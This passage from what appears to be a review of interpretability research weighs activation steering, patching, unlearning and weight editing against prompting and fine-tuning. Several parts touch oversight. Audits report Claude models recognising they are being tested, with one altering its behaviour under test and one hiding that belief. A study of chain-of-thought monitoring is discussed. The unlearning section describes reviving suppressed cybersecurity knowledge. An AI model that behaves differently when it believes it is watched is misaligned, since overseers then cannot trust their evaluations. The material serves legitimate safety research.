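The transplants suggest that these tokens carry information about the move. Transplanting the whole activations changed the move in 25.0% of cases, and the new move was the donor's about five times out of six. If the transplants had only disrupted the model's choice, the new move would have matched the donor's about a third of the time. The transplants may have failed in the other cases because the model had typically settled on its move about halfway through its reasoning, a median of 524 tokens before the end, so tokens outside the 12-token window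 could still carry the original decision.

Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the representation is causally irrelevant. They tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces, and had no positive control because they knew of no vector that steers this model.

### An influence that nobody could locate

Patching can fail in the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) told a distilled DeepSeek R1 model with 14 billion parameters that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was wrong. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without this cue but chose the professor's answer with it.

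To find where the cue acts, they patched activations from the run without the cue into the run with it. They scored each patch by the normalised logit difference between the right answer and the professor's, which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for the right answer. They then compared scores on questions where the cue had changed the answer with scores on similar questions where it hadn't. Patching a site responsible for the cue's influence should score higher on the first group.

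They ran seven tests, varying where they patched and how they chose the sites. Only one, a scan of six layers and the last 24 tokens, found sites with a larger effect in the changed cases. This difference disappeared when they patched the selected sites together, and also when they chose sites on some questions and tested them on others. The scan had probably selected sites where the effect was larger by chance.

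The seven failures aren't strong evidence that no such site exists. The score divides by the cue's effect on the model's preference, so if that effect was close to zero on a comparison question, a tiny change gives a large score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the negative differences show. They say the cue's influence may be spread out and depend on context, or their methods may be too limited.

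The cue's effect was nevertheless easy to detect. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 test cases correctly when given the question, the reasoning, the monitored model's answer and the correct answer. But the monitored model had given the professor's answer in every changed case and the right answer in every other, so a rule based only on the final answer also scored 22 out of 22. GPT-5.4's score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning text helped.

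### Separate directions for words and choices

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) report a more informative null result in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, because other interventions in the same experiment succeeded and serve as positive controls. They steered four models while the models answered personality and risk questionnaires or played two games. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. In both, the reward grows as the player continues, but the player risks losing it.

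They made vectors from several kinds of material and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The table gives the number of combinations of method, model and test in which the vector had an effect:

| Source of the vector | Effect on risks taken in games | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
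| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The vectors made from descriptions changed the models' answers to questionnaires about themselves but not how they played the games. Faulty code can't explain this, since the vectors worked on the questionnaires. The choice of layers can't explain it either, because vectors made from the models' own decisions changed their play at the same layers. Making the description vectors up to eight times as strong didn't help.

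The vectors that changed how a model played the games were nearly at right angles to those that changed its questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the overlap between them, each vector kept 92% to 102% of its effect. When they combined a vector for bolder play with one for more cautious self-description, or the reverse, the model's play and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. So researchers can't rely on a questionnaire to check what steering has changed.

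The vectors made from instructions seem to be an exception because they affected both, but much of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity, such as being told to flip as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed directions for such cues, only 32% of the effect remained. Vectors made from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect, but had only 7% as much effect on the other game. They may represent bold play in one game rather than a general taste for risk, and it isn't clear that these models have one.

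### Several explanations for one failure

When steering fails, there are several possible explanations, and further tests can help to distinguish them:

| Possible explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer, token or component | Repeat the intervention elsewhere | It works in some other place |
| Wrong direction or subspace | Patch the whole activation at the same place | This works although the direction failed |
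| Information spread over many places | Patch several layers and tokens together | Only the joint patch works |
| Non-linear coding | Compare linear and non-linear probes | The non-linear probe reads much more |
| Backup components | Remove a component and its possible backups together | The behaviour fails only when all are gone |
| Information present but unused | Erase it wherever probes can read it | The behaviour stays the same |

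No single test can establish why an intervention fails. For example, a non-linear probe may outperform a linear one because it is more flexible, even if the model doesn't use a non-linear code. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) combines two checks. One patches in the model's own activation from a run that shows the target behaviour. The other adds the steering vector, scaled to the usual difference between runs. If the patch works and the vector doesn't, the intervention is probably in the right place but uses the wrong vector.

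An average effect of zero may also hide effects that cancel out, if a vector makes some answers more truthful and others less. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore reports steering in which the vector's sign depends on the right answer for each trial. On the trials where both signs were tested, neither had an effect.

### The wrong place or the wrong moment

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best layer for reading an emotion is also the best for steering. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which processes text, sound and images, probes worked best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a vector for joy there raised the probability that a classifier called the output joyful by only 0.02, the same increase as from a random vector. Steering at four middle and later layers raised it by 0.55.

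The paper describes this as a 26-fold difference between reading and steering layers, but the comparison is also between one injection and four. A fairer comparison uses a single injection at layer 18, which raised the probability by 0.15, with a 95% interval that just included zero. This still suggests that the last layer is a poor place to steer. By then the model has almost no computation left that could use the vector.

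The component matters as well as the layer. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes usually read information best from the residual stream, but that steering gains came mainly from changing MLP outputs.

A probe may also read the information too late for steering to use it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of thought. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering settings noticeably improved the model's answers.

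Liu's probe read the last token of the finished response. At the end of the question, before the model had begun to reason, accuracy was only 54.4% (chance was 50%), so information about the error may have appeared only as the model made the error. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a probe trained to predict correct answers may detect the answer a model has committed to rather than the reasoning behind it.

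### Later layers that replace or cancel a change

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied backup components in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the later layers responded. In their examples, removing attention layer 18's contribution made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the most probable token, also reduced it less.

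In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues separate the direct effect, which a layer has while all the others keep their usual outputs, from the total effect after the others have responded. They use a small model to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. A component passes on its input u as x, and the output is

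y = x + f(x, u)

- **Self-repair:** f is 0 as long as x = u, and otherwise f = u. If we set x to 0, the output is still u because a backup has taken over.
- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is 0 whatever x is, because a later component always cancels it.

Under both self-repair and erasure, changing x has no effect on the output. In self-repair, x normally produces the output. In erasure, a probe can read the input from x, but that information never reaches the output through x. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring f before and after the intervention, because the backup in self-repair is inactive until they disturb x.

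Cancellation seems to be common in real models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, making a layer's output larger made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The correction almost completely cancelled some directions but reinforced others.

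Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why steering often needs very large vectors. However, they amplified the layers' own outputs, and the next layer may respond differently to a steering vector unlike its usual inputs. Experimenters can check by measuring how much of their vector remains one or two layers later.

A model may also undo the effect of steering as it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that begin a steered answer and then correct themselves partway through. Without steering, the models did not correct themselves on the same prompts. An experimenter who scored only the end of the answer could miss that the steering had worked at first.

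### Present but unused, or used for something else

Liu tested whether the steering failed because the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads. Erasing the direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas erasing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, so something in that direction matters to the model's answers. Non-linear probes did little or no better than linear ones, which makes a hidden non-linear code less likely.

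Liu attributes the failure to information about the errors being mixed up with the computation needed to answer the question. About 88% of the vector for these errors matched a general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering with this shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The explanation is plausible, but the damage from erasing the direction doesn't show that the model uses the information about errors in particular, because the model may need something else that shares the direction.

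Any test that erases information has this problem, and if the behaviour survives, the probe may have missed a remaining copy of the information. A stronger test would change only the relevant information in the activation and check whether the model gives the predicted new answer, as the successful swaps between reasoning problems do.

### What a positive control can rule out

Liu used the same code to add a refusal vector, and this changed how often the model refused (p = 0.008). This control makes a programming error unlikely, but it doesn't show that any fixed vector could have corrected the medical errors. Refusal is a much easier target because the same vector can make a model refuse many different requests, while the right medical answer depends on the question.

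A better control is a vector known to change the same behaviour at the same place, as the vectors made from the models' own choices did in Kocielnik and colleagues' games. Where no such vector is known, patching in the whole activation from a suitable run gives a rough idea of how much control to expect. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, this produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases, so the steering vector's 3.6% should be compared with 20.8% rather than 100%. The vector still did no better than chance, but most of its shortfall from 100% remained even when they patched in the whole activation at those tokens.

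## Whether mechanistic insight gives better control than other methods

People who want to change a model's behaviour don't have to touch its activations. They can ask for the new behaviour in the prompt or train the model. If they do want a steering vector, they can optimise one by gradient descent without interpreting anything. If knowing the mechanism improves control, methods that use it should do better than these on at least one of four measures:

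- success rate, the share of outputs that show the intended behaviour
- coherence, whether the text is still grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt
- side effects on abilities that the experimenter didn't mean to change
- transfer to prompts and tasks unlike those used to design the intervention

No single measure is enough, because a strong push can raise the success rate while ruining the text.

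### Interpretable features and a simple request

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried to make four small models mention topics such as coffee, yoga or San Francisco. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts that left room for any of the topics, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". Each interpretability method translates an activation x into a list of readable features z. The researchers raised one feature and translated the result back into an activation:

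z = f(x)

z′ = z with the chosen feature raised

x′ = g(z′)

In the logit lens, each feature is the score of one token, so steering towards yoga means raising the score of "yoga". The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers had to pick a feature by its label. They also steered with average-difference vectors and probe weights. Like Raj, they measured the strength of each change relative to the activation's length.

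The two lenses generally did best. They reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while keeping coherence within one point of the unaltered models' average. But all the methods did worse than a prompt that asked the model to talk about the topic. Prompting also generally did better when the goal was religious language, gendered language or French.

The lenses' lead over the other methods is weak evidence that understanding a model helps to control it, because an output counted as a success if it contained the right word, and raising that word's score is the most direct way to make a model write it. The logit lens couldn't steer towards French, since no token stands for a whole language. The probes classified every test sentence correctly but steered poorly, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental patterns in the training sentences. Bad labels made the autoencoders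 less effective. A feature labelled as references to coffee might actually respond to beans, so raising it produced mentions of coffee only some of the time.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering models towards given concepts, similarly found that even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think this was partly unfair to autoencoders. When they used a supervised pipeline to select and label the features, autoencoders came close on the same benchmark to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. That supports Bhalla and colleagues' suspicion that the labels were a large part of the problem. But supervised selection needs the same kind of labelled data as fine-tuning, and the autoencoders still did not outperform LoRA.

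Newer lenses seem to share the limits of older ones. The J-lens translates an activation into words the model is disposed to output. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) ran it backwards on Qwen3 1.7B to turn a few words into a steering vector. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capitals, but were brittle for behaviours that a few words can't express.

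Knowing how later parts of the network use a feature may help more with steering than knowing what activates it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to those later parts predict whether it will steer the model. This mechanistic information is useful because you can't tell from a feature's label whether it will steer, since a feature can respond reliably to coffee without making the model talk about it.

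### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took a cheaper route. They worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and used the MLP neurons that a model already has. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, scaled by its activation a:

contribution = a · w

Each w is therefore a possible steering vector that requires no training. To find suitable neurons, Shone and Dunlap used the passages that activate a neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and the J-lens reading of what it writes. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons.

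These vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

So interpretation gave about the same control with less data, which helps someone who has a description of a behaviour but no labelled examples of it. This isn't evidence of better control. It also doesn't show that steering works through the model's normal process, because the neuron normally adds w only in contexts that activate it, while steering adds its vector regardless of context.

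### Unlearning that hides what it should remove

The same study gives a stronger reason to examine a model's internals. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and then check the result with a multiple-choice test. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

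An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that the test has 1,987 questions and that some of the models scored close to 25% on it, which is what guessing among four letters would give. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

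The researchers found that the training hides answers in two ways. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, build something like a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's computation. Four others let the answer form in the middle layers, then suppress it near the output by driving neurons that are active on all text to at least three times their usual strength.

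Knowing this made the unlearning easy to reverse. In several models, the researchers reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed the single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. The right answer then ranked first in 72–84% of cases, compared with 32–47% before.

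However, scoring the outputs differently gave the first sign that the knowledge had survived, and this requires no interpretability. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had also shown in 2024 that fine-tuning can bring unlearned knowledge back. They trained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts and tested them on others that couldn't be deduced from these. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level. The two experiments used different models and measures, so they don't show which attack recovers more. But studying the neurons also explains how the knowledge stayed hidden, and therefore what a better unlearning method would have to change.

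### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

The most widely discussed recent case concerns a model that repaired another model. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it by gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, lists the results:

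| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking mode on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. In thinking mode, the small model writes a chain of thought before answering. Without the edit, it tended to repeat the same few lines until it ran out of tokens, and the edit mostly stopped this.

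Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as a sign that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that it was activation steering in another form. By their account, Astra did the following:

1. It read Qwen's transcripts and confirmed that looping was a serious problem.
2. It wrote short synthetic texts in pairs, with and without repetition, and used them to build a direction d that isolates looping.
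3. It looked for the places in the model where a push along this direction would help.
4. It changed the output matrices of the MLPs at those places.

Let a be the activations of an MLP's neurons, W its output matrix, and v a vector that determines how strongly to push. In symbols, the edit is

W′ = W + dvᵀ

so that the MLP's output becomes

W′a = Wa + (v · a)d

An ordinary steering vector adds αd with a fixed α. Here the neurons set the strength through v · a, which changes from token to token, so Wang and colleagues call the edit context-dependent steering. The edit has the same form as a ROME edit.

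This description led to improvements. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained v, which made the edit more effective. Barry noticed that choosing v is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in about a minute. Astra had chosen v by trial and error, which took about eight hours and 28 forward passes. Barry's version changed an eighth as many weights and worked about as well.

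### Reading transcripts or knowing a mechanism

Much of the diagnosis came from the model's behaviour. Qwen is described in its documentation as prone to thinking loops, looping was listed in the prompt to Astra as a possible problem, and it was obvious in the transcripts. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that 85 of the first 96 practice answers ran to the token limit.

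Testing edits on the running model also seems to have been essential. When Takehi and colleagues let Astra run only 10 or 25 batches of problems, the edited models scored 12.3% and 14.1%, and most answers still hit the limit. The score rose sharply only with 50 batches. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) adds that Astra worked from raw weights alone only on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For the Qwen edit, it wrote Python programs and ran the model. In another experiment, Astra tried to identify a sycophantic version of the small model Gemma 3. It failed when it could only analyse the weights with Python, but succeeded in all three attempts when it could also see attention patterns from running the model.

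Astra did need some knowledge of the model's internals, since it had to find a useful direction and the right layers, 15 and 19. A direction built from its synthetic texts also worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's real transcripts, perhaps because the texts in each synthetic pair differed in little except the repetition. Barry's best version, which reused Astra's direction and layers, scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 47.8% when Barry used a different direction.

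But none of this explains why Qwen starts to loop, or which steps lead from one repetition to the next. Astra knew that a direction accompanies looping and that pushing against it helps. Roughly as much was known about the backtracking and confidence vectors. The edit is therefore good evidence that a well-chosen intervention can control a model, but it does little to show that knowing a mechanism made the control possible.

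An even simpler remedy was to leave thinking mode off, which is the default for Qwen3.5-0.8B. A user who reran the experiment with the recommended settings for non-thinking mode found that the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how one counts answers. Only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit. Takehi and colleagues reply that switching thinking off doesn't fix the weights, which is true and matters to anyone who needs thinking mode. In a separate replication by Jonathan Coletti, the edited model with thinking on scored 50.2%, against 45.8% for the unedited model with thinking off, so the edit may have kept some benefit from the longer reasoning.

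Coletti also found that the edit, meant to repair the model's behavior with thinking on, slightly lowered its scores with thinking off. In that mode, the edited model scored 2.2 percentage points lower than the unedited one on MATH-500 (95% interval 0.1 to 4.3), 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval.

The edit transferred to new tasks when looping was what held the model back. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's best edit raised the MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues say that fixing loops lets a model finish answers it could already work out.

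### The same fault repaired by training

Takehi and colleagues ruled out gradient descent, so their experiment couldn't show whether training would have done better. Syed (2026) supplied that comparison in *A Bias in Disguise*. Syed took the model's own correct answers to training problems, found the weights with the largest gradients, and fine-tuned only those. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough.

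With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy in thinking mode rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Changing 1,398 weights in random positions gave an accuracy of only 16.3%. The choice of weights was therefore crucial, but it was based on the gradient rather than on an interpretation of the model.

Syed worked out how the training controlled the model only afterwards, by studying the changes it had made to the weights. These were concentrated in the first three layers, each time on the dimension of the activations that varied least. Because that dimension is nearly constant, changing the weights attached to it has almost the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream. The model has no bias terms that could do this. Syed tested the explanation by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, and this matched the accuracy of an edited model.

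Neither method did better at every token limit under Takehi and colleagues' settings. At 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit reached 52.1%, compared with 45.6% to 45.7% for Syed's full-strength edits. Syed's edits did better at every limit up to 16,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, they reached 39.5% and Astra's reached 6.7%, a large difference for anyone who pays per token.

Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength gave the best result. It scored 62.2% at 32,000 tokens, ten points more than Astra's edit alone, and used half as many tokens. The two edits act in different layers, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that a good place to change a model need not be where a behaviour originates. Since their effects partly add up, the edits probably also help in different ways. A researcher who assumed the fault had a single location might have missed this combination.

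### Judging interpretability by its results

Because of evidence like this, some researchers have stopped treating full understanding as the goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced such a change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025). The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now works directly on problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which give objective feedback and stand in for real goals that researchers can't yet measure. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make them believe they had come closer to the real goal.

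They also recommend what Nanda and colleagues call method minimalism, which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought first, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. By that rule, anyone repairing Qwen should have started by turning off thinking mode.

Nanda and colleagues base part of their argument on their own work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They judged the autoencoders by the usual scores for accuracy and sparsity. Those scores improved, but they say they learned little about whether autoencoders were a path to understanding any activation. They learned more when they tested the falsifiable prediction that probes built on autoencoder features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and found that these probes mostly did not.

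The team's main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested and adjusted its behaviour. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Lindsey's team did not have to reverse-engineer the model to do this. A prompt would probably not have worked, because asking a model to forget that it is being tested would remind it of the test.

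Hewitt reaches a similar practical conclusion from vectors that steer a model on four tasks. If a network can respond to any intervention in complicated ways, people concerned with safety should rely on strong evaluations and on whichever methods best control and monitor models.

Joshi and colleagues' demand that researchers exclude rival explanations applies to proxy tasks too. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, subtracting the vector may have revealed a tendency to misbehave that the model suppressed during tests. Or it may have disturbed the model's judgement and created misbehaviour that the model would never show in ordinary use. Either would raise the rate of misbehaviour during the audit, but the 8% rate is a guide to ordinary use only if the first explanation is correct.

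Steering with unrelated vectors of similar strength would help to separate the two, as would tests realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Neither requires a complete account of the network, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Nanda and colleagues already ask for tasks whose results would change a researcher's mind. Joshi and colleagues explain that some results shouldn't do so, because an explanation that leads to the wrong decision about releasing the model would have passed the same test.

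### The critics of mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go much further than the pragmatists. They argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field is built on a flawed assumption, that people can understand a very complex system by breaking it down into small mechanisms. They would rather start with the representations that a whole network uses and treat the details as secondary. Opinion was dividing when they wrote. Google DeepMind had just lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

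Comparisons of control methods give the critics some support, because interpretable features have struggled to match prompts and trained vectors, which don't require an understanding of the model's mechanism. But the field has provided some insight. The analysis of unlearning explains why a model can fail a test of knowledge it still has, and it led to interventions that recovered the answers. Working from the top down is also difficult, because a direction that controls a behaviour may not be one that the model ordinarily uses.

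### The case for understanding the whole network

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all require somebody to know which behaviour to look for. A developer can't collect examples of a habit that nobody suspects, and a model trained to conceal something may pass every test its developers think of. This limitation is the best argument for ambitious reverse engineering, and comparisons of success rates on known behaviours don't address it.

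In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue on philosophical grounds that explaining each part of a system separately doesn't show how the system works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. A steering vector for refusal, for example, doesn't reveal how refusal interacts with the rest of what the model does.

Auditing provides some evidence that internal information can help find unknown behaviours. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than baseline methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. In an audit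 of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

However, these tools show what information a model has, not how it uses that information. They support the case for looking inside a model more than the case for reverse engineering it completely. Whether complete reverse engineering is feasible depends on how orderly networks are, and new evidence supports the optimistic view.

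In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few neurons. Most researchers had believed this for years, and it implied that nobody could read neurons directly. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons (counting positive and negative activation separately) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts had developed from a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together.

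*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for neurons' outputs in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. Even a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can have a consistent output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

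In the most optimistic version of Cammarata's view, clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs. Africa (2026) calls this highly speculative in *David Africa's Shortform*. Even if nearly every neuron has a clear function, several algorithms may still fit the same neurons, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks. Changing an interpretable neuron may also give little control over the model. Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

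Some researchers would pursue the ambitious goal even without a promise of better control. One critic of Nanda and colleagues replied to their post that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. They may both be right, since the first claim is about rare breakthroughs and the second is about most progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes mechanistic interpretability as a slow bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. Comparing today's methods with prompting and fine-tuning can show that this understanding hasn't yet led to better control, but can't rule out that it eventually will.
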